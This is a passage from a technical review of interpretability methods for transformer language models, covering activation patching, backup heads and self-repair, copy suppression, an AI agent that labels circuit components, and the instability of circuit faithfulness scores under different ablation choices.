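| Sum: each adds its share | 2 → 1, half the effect | 0 → 1, half the effect |

In the OR case, a researcher who used only noising would conclude that neither component does anything, although the output fails when both are corrupted. In the AND case, they might think that A produces the output by itself. With only denoising, A looks like the sole source of the output in the OR case and irrelevant in the AND case. A researcher who runs both experiments can tell all three cases apart.

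Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, classified the connections between components in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They searched for a circuit once with noising and once with denoising. They labeled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and a sum if both did. They then removed one or two connections leading into the same component. Removing one AND connection did about as much damage as removing two, while removing one OR connection did little. For sums, removing two did much more damage than removing one.

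This classification depends partly on the circuit sizes the researcher chooses. If the noising search returns many more connections than the denoising search, some sums will look like ANDs, so Chen and colleagues kept the two circuits about the same size. They also found that OR connections typically join backup routes for the same function, while AND connections often join routes with different functions that are all necessary. Knowing how components combine therefore narrows down their possible roles but doesn't identify them, since A and B could give the same results in the table whether they both carry a name or both carry a position.

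### What the patched activation carries

A component that restores the behaviour completely may perform only a small part of the computation. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". Restoring the neuron's activation is enough to recover the right answer, because that activation already reflects what the head did. Restoring the head alone does nothing if "Peace" is still corrupted. A researcher who used only denoising might conclude that the neuron recognises the whole phrase and overlook the head that brings the two words together.

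The choice of prompts also determines what a patch can reveal. For example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can find components that depend on which leader the sentence mentions. It can't find a component that indicates the answer is a country, because that component has much the same activation on both prompts. A positive result therefore shows that a component is sensitive to the difference between the prompts, but several roles may be consistent with that sensitivity.

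Even the direction of an effect can mislead. On a corrupted IOI prompt, the model may strongly favour the wrong name, so a patch that only damages the model will bring the two names' logits closer together. This improves the logit difference, so the component seems to promote the right name even though it doesn't. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking each logit separately.

Patching whole components does not show how their influence reaches the output. Component A might act through component B, or it might act directly while B strengthens or weakens its signal. Path patching can distinguish these cases, because A affects the output directly only in the second.

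### Backup components

The OR case occurs in real models. When Wang and colleagues ablated the three name movers, other heads made up for most of the loss. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) repeated this test and found that the logit difference changed by only 0.28, from 2.57. Ablating the name movers together with the eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

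The backups hide the importance of the name movers, and they also look irrelevant because they do little until the name movers are removed. Gong and colleagues prove that a backup can be completely hidden in this way by constructing a case in which a dormant backup and an irrelevant component have identical activations, gradients and ablation effects in the intact model. No score based on these measurements can distinguish the two.

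Their solution is to ablate each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of main components, and then compare the effects:

growth = (effect after removing the main components) − (effect in the intact model)

In the two-component example, with A as the main component, B's growth is +1 for OR, because removing B has an effect only after A is removed. It is 0 for a sum and −1 for AND, where removing B has no further effect once A is removed. An irrelevant component also has a growth of 0, but removing it has no effect whether or not A is present.

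Ranking GPT-2 small's heads by their growth after the three name movers were removed placed a known backup above another head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best score computed from the intact model alone. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths lowered this to 40%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The backups therefore respond specifically to the loss of the name movers, not to damage in general.

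Compensation also occurs outside the IOI task. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads in several families of models on general text. They compared the resulting change in the correct token's logit with the head's own contribution to that logit. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3. This compensation was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the original contribution, so ablating a useful head improved the prediction.

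Wang and colleagues suspected that backups arise from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that later layers also compensate for an ablated attention layer in models trained without dropout.

Some of the compensation comes from rescaling rather than from another component taking over. Before computing the logits, the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Ablating a head tends to shorten this vector, so the rescaling enlarges the other components' contributions. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect accounts for up to about 30% of self-repair. They conclude that a component's "true effect" is unclear when its direct contribution is large but ablating it changes nothing. One could call such a component irrelevant, or important but compensated for, and ablating it again would not show which description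 is right.

### Labels that describe an attention pattern

Researchers often name a head after what it attends to. Attention patterns are easy to see and often suggest a function, but a head can have a clear pattern and little influence on the output. In TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data, two first-layer heads concentrate their attention to almost the same degree. According to *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), ablating one has a large effect in that layer and ablating the other doesn't.

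*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) found a more serious mismatch in a model trained on gene activity in single cells. The study ranked 324 heads by how well their attention matched known regulatory relationships between genes. Replacing the attention of the top five or ten with uniform attention left the model's score at about 0.704, while ablating 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697, a small but statistically significant drop. The "regulatory" heads seemed to matter less than random ones. Redundancy could hide the contribution of some of them, as in the OR case, but the result doesn't support the label as a description of what they do for the model's predictions.

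*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes an experiment that ablated each of 48 heads in a translation model. Ablating 17 of them substantially reduced translation quality, but the heads with large effects did not always have the most interpretable attention patterns.

Naming heads this way also makes it harder to see how they are related. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) objects that researchers choose a task, find the heads that matter for it, and name them after the task or the pattern. This produces a list of seemingly separate types, although one head can do several things and heads with different names may be closely related.

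### From negative name mover to copy suppression

The first label given to head 10.7 in GPT-2 small fits every observation on one task but misses what the head mainly does. On IOI sentences, the head attends to "Mary" and lowers that name's logit, so Wang and colleagues called it a negative name mover. They speculated that it lowers the model's confidence and so avoids a large loss when the model is wrong.

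McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied the same head on OpenWebText, an open reproduction of GPT-2's training data. They propose a more general role. When earlier components predict a token that has already appeared in the text, head 10.7 attends to that earlier occurrence and lowers the token's logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier components may predict "love" again, and the head suppresses this prediction, which makes "war" more likely. The head lowers the right answer's logit on IOI sentences because "Mary" is also a copied token, but it improves the model's predictions on ordinary text overall.

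The two labels make the same prediction on IOI sentences, so more patching on those sentences would have been unlikely to distinguish them. Their predictions differ on text that contains no names, and on sentences where no earlier component predicts the name the head could attend to.

McDougall and colleagues tested their account in three ways. In a sample of the predictions that the head affected most, 80% met conditions corresponding to the three steps. They then used the weights to compute how the head would change the logits if it attended to each token in the vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, the attended token's own logit was among the ten that fell most. A similar calculation for attention showed that, in 95.7% of cases, predicting a token made the head attend most strongly to that same token.

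The third test measured how much of the head's influence this role accounts for. McDougall and colleagues removed everything from its output except copy suppression. They kept the head's response only to the earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and from that response they kept only the part that lowered each token's own logit. They then compared this reduced head with a full ablation:

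share explained = 1 − D(copy suppression only) / D(head ablated)

D is the average KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's predicted probabilities move from the original ones. The result was 76.9%, which is strong evidence for the head's main role across a wide range of text but leaves almost a quarter of its effect unexplained. The account also doesn't predict exactly when or how strongly the head will act.

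The new role also changes the interpretation of self-repair. Ablating the name movers removes their prediction of "Mary", so the negative heads have less to suppress. This reduced suppression accounts for 39% of the compensation on the IOI task, so the negative heads help restore the answer without copying it or substituting for other components.

Knowing what a head does doesn't establish why training produced it. Head 10.7 reduces GPT-2 small's overconfidence, whereas most other heads increase it. This fits the earlier idea about hedging, but McDougall and colleagues warn that the reduction could be a side effect. The head might instead have formed to correct naive copying by earlier layers. They tested copy suppression as a description of the head's operation, but nobody has established that its purpose is hedging.

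### Expert labels as a substitute for ground truth

If labels can be this misleading, comparing a new explanation with published ones is a questionable way to test it. Haklay and colleagues examined this practice by building an AI agent that assigns roles to the components of six published circuits. The tasks were IOI in two models, comparing years, completing acronyms, naming an object's colour, and tracking which object is in which box.

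The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, received 20 prompts and one component at a time. It could inspect attention patterns, patch activations, and use the logit lens, which converts a component's output directly into token predictions. It proposed several hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and repeated this until it settled on a description. On average, each component took 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls. Claude then grouped components with similar descriptions, and GPT-5 matched each description to the closest role in the original paper.

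The agent's answers often matched the published ones, though seldom perfectly. A simpler system did about as well, even though it had to describe each component in a single pass from a fixed set of results and could not test its ideas. The comparison with published answers did not count the agent's checks of its hypotheses on new sentences, even though such checks would reveal a label that works on only one kind of prompt.

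#### When the published label is doubtful

Some disagreements cast doubt on the experts' labels, as with the supposed previous-token head in Pythia-160M. The same problem arose on a larger scale with the box-tracking circuit in LLaMA-7B. The original description of the circuit labeled 40 of its heads "value fetchers", heads that find the object in the requested box and copy it to the output.

Haklay and colleagues tested these heads on 500 prompts from the task itself. Only 12 of the 40 attended most to the correct object at least half the time. Head 15.5 fitted its label well, since it attended most to the correct object in 90% of cases and its output never favoured a wrong one. Head 24.5 attended most to the correct object in only 17% of cases, and its output favoured a wrong one in 66%. The group may still fetch the right value, but that role doesn't describe every head in it.

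Two descriptions scored as a match can also disagree. In one run, the agent concluded that name mover 9.9 identifies the human recipient of an action, doesn't respond to companies, and carries structural information rather than a particular name. Wang and colleagues had found that the same head copies whichever name it attends to. Both descriptions fit "John gave a drink to", but they imply different behavior on other sentences. A judge that must choose the closest role from a short list may still count them as the same.

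#### Memory and guessing

When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the IOI circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed the main groups of heads and their functions. It correctly identified the name movers, S-inhibition heads and induction heads, but added two wrong heads to the duplicate-token group. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit. During the actual analysis, Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, and most of its descriptions used different terms from the original paper, so its use of memory would have been easy to miss.

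Claude didn't recognise the box-tracking circuit, but it guessed a similar outline from an example sentence. Any procedure for that task has to link objects to boxes, find the requested box, and retrieve its contents, so agreement on such an outline is weak evidence that an investigator has discovered how the model works.

To find out whether the agent used its experimental results at all, Haklay and colleagues mixed them with a randomly shuffled copy:

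noisy result = (1 − α) × original result + α × shuffled result

On the IOI task, performance hardly changed up to α = 0.7 and then fell sharply. The fall shows that the agent wasn't reciting an answer regardless of the data. The steady performance before it is harder to interpret. If a head gives "Mary" an attention weight of 0.9, then at α = 0.7 the original result contributes 0.27 to "Mary", while the shuffled copy adds 0.63 to some random token. If that token varies between prompts, the real pattern could still be visible across several of them. But the agent might also have remembered the answer and looked for signs of it in the data. The experiment can't exclude this, because that strategy would also fail once the data became mostly noise.

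Expert labels create a similar difficulty for methods that don't use a language model. Gong and colleagues scored their ranking of backup heads against the eight that Wang and colleagues had identified. A measure close to the one Wang and colleagues used to pick those heads scored even higher, at 97.1%. It may be the better method for finding backups, but it would have had an advantage anyway because the labels came from a similar measurement.

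### Comparing heads by swapping their weights

Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that needs no expert labels. If two heads have the same function, exchanging their weights should change the model's predictions very little. For each pair of heads in a circuit, they swapped the weights that determine where the heads attend (the query and key weights). In a separate run they swapped the weights that determine what the heads write to the residual stream (the value and output weights). The distance between the two heads is the average effect of these swaps on 40 prompts:

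distance = ½ (√JSD_QK + √JSD_VO)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It compares the model's predictions before and after each swap.

The silhouette score uses these distances to evaluate any proposed grouping of the heads. Let a be a head's average distance from the other members of its group, and b its average distance from the nearest other group. The head's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b. A score near 1 means the head is much closer to its own group than to any other, 0 means it lies between groups, and a negative score means it is closer to another group. The table gives the average score for each circuit. The agent's groupings varied between runs, so the table shows both the mean and the best score across its runs.

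| Circuit | Random groups | Expert groups | Agent, mean | Agent, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Object colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Box tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The expert groups scored higher than the random ones on every task, so the published groupings capture something about the models. But even the best expert score is only 0.21, and for object colours the groups are barely separated. On three tasks the agent's best grouping scored higher than the experts'. We can't tell from this measure whether the agent found a better account of the circuit in those cases or just a grouping that scores well with this distance metric.

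The score also cannot support a claim about what role a group of heads has, only the claim that the heads share one. If someone swapped the labels "name mover" and "induction head" but left the groups alone, every number in the table would stay the same.

The distance may also be wrong. Swapping the weights of a dormant backup head might barely change the output, which would make it look similar to heads with different functions. Conversely, two heads might perform the same operation on differently encoded information, so neither would work in the other's place. Haklay and colleagues applied the measure only to attention heads and presented it as a proof of concept.

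### Whether a role belongs to the component or to the task

The underlying question in these disputes is whether a component has one role for all tasks and inputs, or has roles only relative to a particular task and set of inputs.

Copy suppression in head 10.7 is the best example of a general role. The head's weights are the same on every input, and copy suppression accounts for most of its effect on ordinary text. It also explains the head's behaviour on a task unrelated to names. When a random sequence of tokens repeats, the head lowers the logit of the token that would continue the repetition, more strongly than any other head in the model does. Calling the head a negative name mover on one task and an "anti-induction" head on another would describe one operation as two.

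The backup name movers also support this view. Rushing and Nanda found that these heads move names on more general text without any ablation. They start doing so on IOI sentences if they receive the residual stream that the ordinary name movers receive. The heads can move names in both situations, so "backup" describes their situation on one task rather than what they can do.

A component's contribution depends on what the rest of the network does with its output, which is one reason to treat its role as relative. Induction heads normally help to continue a repeated sequence, but in the IOI circuit later heads use their output as a pointer to a position. The induction heads' weights are the same in both cases, but it would be wrong to explain how the network does the IOI task by saying that these heads predict the next token.

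Measurements of a role also depend on the inputs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) assigned roles to heads from their attention on the task under study rather than reusing labels from earlier work, on the grounds that functional roles depend on the input distribution. Even then, only 77–87% of heads kept the same label between samples. The 76.9% figure for copy suppression is an average over OpenWebText and could differ on other text. The weights determine what a head does on every input, but any short summary of that behavior has to give some inputs more weight than others.

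Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for both the operation a head performs and its contribution to a task. For example, the operation may be lowering the logit of a token that earlier components have predicted, and the contribution may be making the model less confident in "Mary". The operation can be general even though the contribution changes from task to task. Predicting how a model will behave on new inputs requires knowing the operation, while explaining a particular answer also requires knowing how the rest of the network used the head's output.

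A claim that a component performs a general operation needs much more evidence than most published labels have. McDougall and colleagues had to test both the weights and a large sample of ordinary text to support one such claim about one of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. A label based on patching a few sentence templates supports a claim only about those templates, and the value fetchers show that the label may not hold for every head even on those templates.

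## What a faithfulness score does and does not show

Most papers report their circuits' faithfulness rather than comparing the circuits with expert labels. Faithfulness is the match between the circuit's output and the full model's when the rest of the model is ablated. Measuring it requires no ground truth or judgement about roles, and a computer can repeat it for thousands of candidate circuits. Automated search methods use similar scores to decide which connections to keep, so a fault in the score affects both the circuits researchers find and the ones they accept.

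Researchers use the word for two different aims. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, point out that some papers measure how well a circuit does the task, and others how closely it copies the model. They separate the two by computing the normalised score F for circuits of many sizes, where k is the share of the model's connections that the circuit keeps:

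CPR = ∫ F(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − F(k)| dk

A higher circuit performance ratio (CPR) is better, while the ideal circuit–model distance (CMD) is 0. Leaving the negative name movers out of the IOI circuit raises its score to 1.14, which counts for the circuit under CPR and against it under CMD. Only CMD suits a researcher who wants to describe the learned algorithm.

F also averages over prompts, so wide margins on some can offset wrong answers on others. Zhang and colleagues tested a published circuit for the Docstring task, in which a small transformer predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. Under resampling ablation, the circuit scored 0.765 but gave the model's answer on only 47% of the prompts the model got right.

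### One circuit, many scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined how much these scores depend on the experimenter. Anyone who tests a circuit by ablation has to decide:

- how finely to divide the model, for example into whole heads or single neurons
- whether to ablate components, the connections between them, or entire paths from input to output
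- what to insert: zeros, random noise, an average, or an activation from another prompt
- whether to ablate at every token position or only at some
- whether to destroy the signal on a normal prompt or restore it on a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

No two of the seven earlier studies they compared made all six choices the same way.

Wang and colleagues obtained a faithfulness score of 87% for the IOI circuit by mean-ablating whole heads outside it. They had described the circuit as a set of particular connections, but this method keeps every connection between the remaining heads, including many that are not in their diagram. When Miller and colleagues ablated the excluded connections instead, the median score rose well above 100%, which means the circuit as described separates the two names more strongly than GPT-2 small does. Scores fell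 when they inserted activations from single prompts instead of averages, and fell again when they ablated at every token position.

A faithfulness score also depends on how it is averaged across prompts. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100%, but averaging the two ratios, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues found that the second gives substantially higher scores for the same circuit. Scores on some individual prompts reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the model's logit difference is close to zero.

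The Docstring circuit's score was just as unstable. Its discoverers specified the circuit by connections and token positions, but tested it by resampling whole heads at all positions. Resampling the excluded connections instead would have given them much less confidence in the circuit, and mean-ablating those connections would have given them more. Restricting the circuit to the specified positions lowered the score sharply, which suggests that other positions also contribute.

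More recent scores from Zhang and colleagues show that the choice of ablation can also change which circuit looks best. The last column uses a method explained below.

| Circuit | Mean | Resampling | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, published | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| Docstring, published | 1.017 | 0.765 | 0.998 |
| Docstring, ACDC, 129 connections | 0.729 | 0.918 | 1.006 |
| Docstring, ACDC, 52 connections | 0.990 | 0.866 | 0.898 |
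| Docstring, EAP-IG, 500 connections | 0.651 | 0.842 | 1.043 |

The published Docstring circuit has an almost perfect faithfulness score under mean ablation, while the 129-connection circuit has a mediocre one. Under resampling, the published circuit scores the worst of the four.

Some of this variation can be avoided simply by testing a circuit in the terms used to describe it, as Miller and colleagues recommend. A claim about connections, for example, should be tested on connections. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components, rather than only those the search had chosen, raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Matching the test to the description does not settle the choice of replacement value, because a circuit's description does not specify what values the rest of the network should take.

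### The ablation sets the task

Miller and colleagues argue that a set of prompts has no single correct circuit until the researcher chooses an ablation method. Mean ablation preserves the information that a name comes next, so the IOI circuit only has to determine which name. Zero ablation removes that information too, so the circuit must also include whatever makes the model produce a name.

They demonstrate the point on a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known because Tracr compiled it from source code. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection, from the input to an attention head, matters only because it carries each token's position. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resampling this connection changes nothing and the circuit can omit it. Zero ablation removes the position information, so the circuit must include the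 connection.

An earlier study had tested three search algorithms on this model. It defined the correct circuit as the connections needed under zero ablation but searched with resampling, and the algorithms appeared to miss part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues used resampling for both and adapted two of the algorithms to work on connections, all three recovered the circuit perfectly. So even when the program is known, a researcher can mark a correct circuit wrong by using the wrong ablation to decide what belongs in it.

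By this argument, some of the disagreement between scores is harmless, since a circuit may be adequate for choosing between two names but inadequate for deciding to write a name. Other disagreements come from choices that aren't meant to change the task, such as the order in which the ratios are averaged or the number of reference sentences used to compute the mean. Using more reference sentences also raised the IOI score.

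Resampling can also add wrong information while removing the right information. In one task, Pythia 2.8B has to say which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean-ablating the whole model gives an accuracy of about 33%, which is chance. Resampling the whole model gives 0%, because the donor prompt always concerns an athlete from a different sport and its activations point to that sport.

### Optimal ablation

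*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls these two effects spoofing and deletion. Spoofing can make the model treat a prompt as if it were a different one, or give later layers a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Only deletion is relevant to measuring how much a component's information matters.

For example, suppose a component outputs +1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the other half, and later layers use only the square of that number. The square is always 1, so it carries no information about the prompt. Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average, 0, which makes the square 0 and changes the model's output. The component then looks important, even though replacing its output with 1 on every prompt would leave the model's output unchanged.

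Optimal ablation looks for such a harmless constant. For a component A, it inserts

a* = the value of a that minimises E[ L(M_A(X, a), M(X)) ]

Here M(X) is the intact model's output on prompt X, M_A(X, a) is its output with the component held at a, and L is a measure of the difference between them, such as KL divergence. Li and Janson start with a at the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

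They prove that no replacement chosen without regard to the prompt can give a lower expected loss than the optimal constant, a*. Zero and the mean are constants, so a* does at least as well as either. Resampling picks its replacement at random, so its expected loss is an average of the losses of many constants, which cannot be lower than the smallest of them. Since a* also carries no information about the prompt, any extra loss under the older methods must come from spoofing.

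On the IOI task, this extra loss made up most of the total. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 18% of that under resampling and 33% of that under mean ablation. Among circuits with 1,000 connections, the best under optimal ablation had a loss 62% lower than the best under mean ablation and 88% lower than the best under resampling.

The published IOI circuit also compares better with alternatives under optimal ablation. Under the older methods, Li and Janson could find smaller circuits with about 85% lower loss than the published one. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size improved on it by only 29%. They take this as evidence for their method because a careful manual analysis has probably found the important parts. That argument assumes the published circuit is roughly right, so it can't also be used as evidence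 for the circuit.

Optimal ablation answers the objection about spoofing but not the other one. A constant can supply anything that all the prompts share, so the IOI circuit still doesn't have to compute that a name comes next. The constants are also optimized to make the reduced model imitate the full one, so the score measures how well the model could perform without the excluded parts, not necessarily what those parts normally do. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the published IOI circuit scored 0.906 under optimal ablation but reproduced only 10% of the model's errors.

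### When the worse circuit scores higher

Unstable scores could still be useful if they ranked circuits correctly. Geng and colleagues tested this by comparing circuits of exactly the same size. They used ten small InterpBench models, whose mechanisms are known, and four tasks with published circuits (IOI, Docstring, acronyms and Greater-Than). In Greater-Than, GPT-2 small continues a sentence such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year.

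To keep search algorithms out of the experiment, they made the circuits by editing a reference circuit. Each edit removed some of its connections and added the same number from outside, chosen at random. The edits ranged from a single connection to 75% of the circuit, with up to 30 versions of each size. Geng and colleagues then measured two things:

- The faithfulness score is the negative of the average KL divergence between the predictions of the intact model and those of the circuit, on 100 prompts. They computed it separately under resampling, mean and zero ablation.
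- Q is the share of answers on 100 other prompts for which the circuit, always under resampling, agrees with the intact model. On Greater-Than, Q instead counts how often the circuit names a later year.

They call a pair misranked if the circuit with the lower Q has the higher faithfulness score. The table gives the percentage of pairs of edited circuits that are misranked. The figure in brackets is how many percentage points of Q a researcher would lose on average by choosing the circuit with the higher score in a misranked pair.

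| Task | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1 (2.8) | 24.7 (6.3) | 19.5 (15.0) |
| Greater-Than | 4.4 (1.2) | 6.2 (1.1) | 53.4 (25.5) |
| Docstring | 5.6 (1.5) | 12.7 (3.6) | 18.6 (5.5) |
| Acronyms | 7.8 (4.0) | 20.2 (15.7) | 33.8 (25.5) |

Leaving ties aside, a score unrelated to Q would misrank about half of the pairs. The scores misrank far fewer under resampling, but on Greater-Than under zero ablation they do no better than chance.

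Real search methods produce circuits that are harder to tell apart. Geng and colleagues ran four of them 30 times on each task: ACDC, the gradient-based methods EAP and EAP-IG, and Edge-SP, which learns which connections to keep. On the four tasks with published circuits, resampling misranked 13.2% of the circuit pairs from Edge-SP, 15.9% from EAP, 20.6% from ACDC and 24.4% from EAP-IG. Scoring by logit difference or by the difference in probabilities gave similar overall rates.

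Most of these mistakes are small. The median loss was 0.67 percentage points, or two answers out of 300 (100 prompts with three donors each) on a task with one answer per prompt. Only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs had a loss of five points or more. With such small differences, some reversals probably reflect the particular prompts in each sample. But KL divergence measures the whole distribution of predictions while Q measures only the answer, so the two would sometimes disagree even with unlimited prompts.

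Changing the ablation can change which circuit gets the highest faithfulness score. On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the published circuit agreed with the model on 99% of new prompts, while the 30 circuits found by ACDC agreed on 94.7% on average. None of the 30 outscored the published circuit under resample ablation, but all of them did under mean ablation, so a researcher choosing by the mean-ablation score would have rejected the circuit that best matched the model.

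#### Circuits running in an altered network

Geng and colleagues' explanation is that an ablation also changes the circuit it is meant to isolate, an effect they call context distortion. A retained head still computes its own queries, keys and values, but from a residual stream that now contains replaced signals, so it may attend to different positions than it does in the intact model. Two circuits can react differently to the same replacements, and the one that is disrupted less gets the higher score.

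They tested the idea on 100 misranked pairs of circuits from the search methods. Each pair differed by at least half a point of Q and stayed misranked on both sets of prompts. For each pair, they restored the intact model's signals on some of the excluded connections, without changing either circuit, and recomputed the scores. For 96 pairs, they found a set of connections that corrected the ranking, including on prompts they had not used to find it. Restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough for 60 pairs.

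This is good evidence that the surrounding signals can determine which circuit scores higher. The figure of 96 needs care because Geng and colleagues tried up to 50 random sets per pair and counted a case as a success if any of them worked. They also acknowledge that the restored signals may give a circuit information it could not have computed alone, so they don't propose restoration as a better scoring method.

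#### What "better" means here

Q itself measures behaviour. A circuit with a high Q gives the model's answers but may compute them differently from the model. Misranking therefore shows that faithfulness can fail to predict agreement on new prompts. As Geng and colleagues say, it doesn't show that the score picked the wrong mechanism.

Q also depends on resampling. The rise from 4.4% to 53.4% on Greater-Than means that zero ablation and resampling rank the same circuits very differently. We can call zero ablation's ranking wrong only if we accept resampling as the standard, and Miller and colleagues would say that the two methods define different tasks for a circuit.

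The InterpBench models partly avoid this problem, because their reference circuits are the mechanisms they really have. Under zero ablation, 539 of 1,769 edited circuits outscored the reference despite having a lower Q. On one task, the circuits that did so agreed with the model 61 percentage points less often, on average, than the true mechanism did. Edited circuits with a lower Q outscored the reference only 84 times under mean ablation and 50 times under resampling, and none of those 50 lost as much as five points. Zero ablation is clearly the least reliable of the three for recognising a known mechanism, at least in these small models.

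### What a high or a low score supports

A high score is evidence that the circuit is sufficient to produce roughly the model's output on the tested prompts when the rest of the network is replaced in the chosen way. This evidence is stronger if the score stays high under several ablation methods and on individual prompts.

A high faithfulness score does not show that the model depends on the circuit. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) describes a set of heads in a Llama model that scored well on several languages when all other heads were set to zero. Ablating those heads did much less damage than ablating the study's main circuit. The paper suggests that other heads can perform the same function, or that zeroing the rest removed heads that interfered. To test for this dependence, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) pairs faithfulness with a second measurement,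 in which ablating the circuit should do as much harm as ablating the entire model.

A circuit the model depends on may not be very specific to its task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits of heads and MLP layers for six tasks. When they used EAP-IG to extract the circuits, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating other tasks' circuits did. The circuits consisted largely of the same MLP layers, which the models seem to need for almost everything. Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific to their task, but few neurons recurred from one prompt to the next.

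A high faithfulness score also does not predict the effect of modifying the model. *CircuitKIT* (2026) compared faithfulness with the performance that models kept after pruning, the permanent removal of components. The relationship was positive on some tasks and negative on others, and where it was strongest, more faithful circuits were worse guides to which components could be removed safely.

A low score can mean that the circuit lacks something the task requires, or that the replaced signals disrupted a circuit that works well in the intact model. Optimal ablation helps to separate these cases. If a circuit does badly even with the best constants, no replacement that ignores the prompt would have made it do well, so the circuit must be missing information about the prompt. A poor result under optimal ablation is therefore stronger evidence against a circuit than a good result is in its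 favour. This inference assumes that the search found the best constants, and it holds only for the loss they minimise. In the table of scores above, Zhang and colleagues fitted the constants to KL divergence but scored the circuits by their margins, which is how the published IOI circuit could do worse under optimal ablation than under mean ablation.

A faithfulness score does not show what any component does, because the calculation uses only the list of components and connections to keep. Two researchers might agree on the 26 IOI heads but disagree about whether the S-inhibition heads signal the repeated name or its position. Their circuits would have the same score under every ablation. A circuit that omits half of the necessary heads will score badly even if the researcher has described the other half correctly.

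A test of proposed roles has to use them to decide which activations to replace. Causal scrubbing, which the solvers of Casper's challenges used, does this by swapping only activations that the proposed account treats as equivalent. It is a harder test to pass. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studied models with unusually few non-zero weights, which makes their circuits small and relatively easy to read. The circuits did well under mean ablation but were not fully faithful by causal scrubbing's standards, and in early experiments even one of its conditions was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

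## Why one network can fit many explanations

Different circuits may have equally good faithfulness scores, and researchers who agree on a circuit may still disagree about what its parts do. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether researchers' criteria ever single out one explanation. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that satisfies the stated criteria. The term comes from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data and modelling assumptions allow only one set of parameter values.

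Several explanations of a network can be true at once. One person might say that a program sorts a list, and another might describe every comparison and swap. These descriptions differ only in how much detail they give. Explanations of different behaviours can also both be true. Méloux and colleagues therefore call two explanations incompatible only if they concern the same behaviour, simplify the network in the same way, and still differ on the algorithm or on which parts of the network carry it out.

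Two explanations that place the same algorithm in different neurons may both be right, because a network can do the same computation twice. But if they disagree about whether the output depends on a certain neuron, they can't both be right.

### Listing every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It was small enough that they could test every possible circuit.

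Researchers usually work in one of two directions, and Méloux and colleagues tried both. In the first, they looked for circuits and then interpreted them:

1. They took every part of the network that connects the inputs to the output, deleted the rest, and ran what remained on the XOR data. They kept the circuits that made no errors.
2. They interpreted each circuit neuron by neuron, starting from the inputs. A neuron's activation is a continuous number, so they looked for a threshold that turns it into a 0 or a 1 in a way that matches a logic gate, such as AND or OR, applied to the neurons that feed it.
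3. When several thresholds or gates fitted, they followed each one separately. They did not count readings that merely swap the labels 0 and 1.

This produced 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 readings each, or about 45,500 explanations of one tiny network.

In the other direction, they started with two formulas for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that could hold each formula's intermediate values. They tested each placement by swapping activations between inputs and checking whether the output changed as the formula predicted, which is what IIA measures. In total, 159 placements passed perfectly, including some for each formula.

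#### Two readings of one circuit

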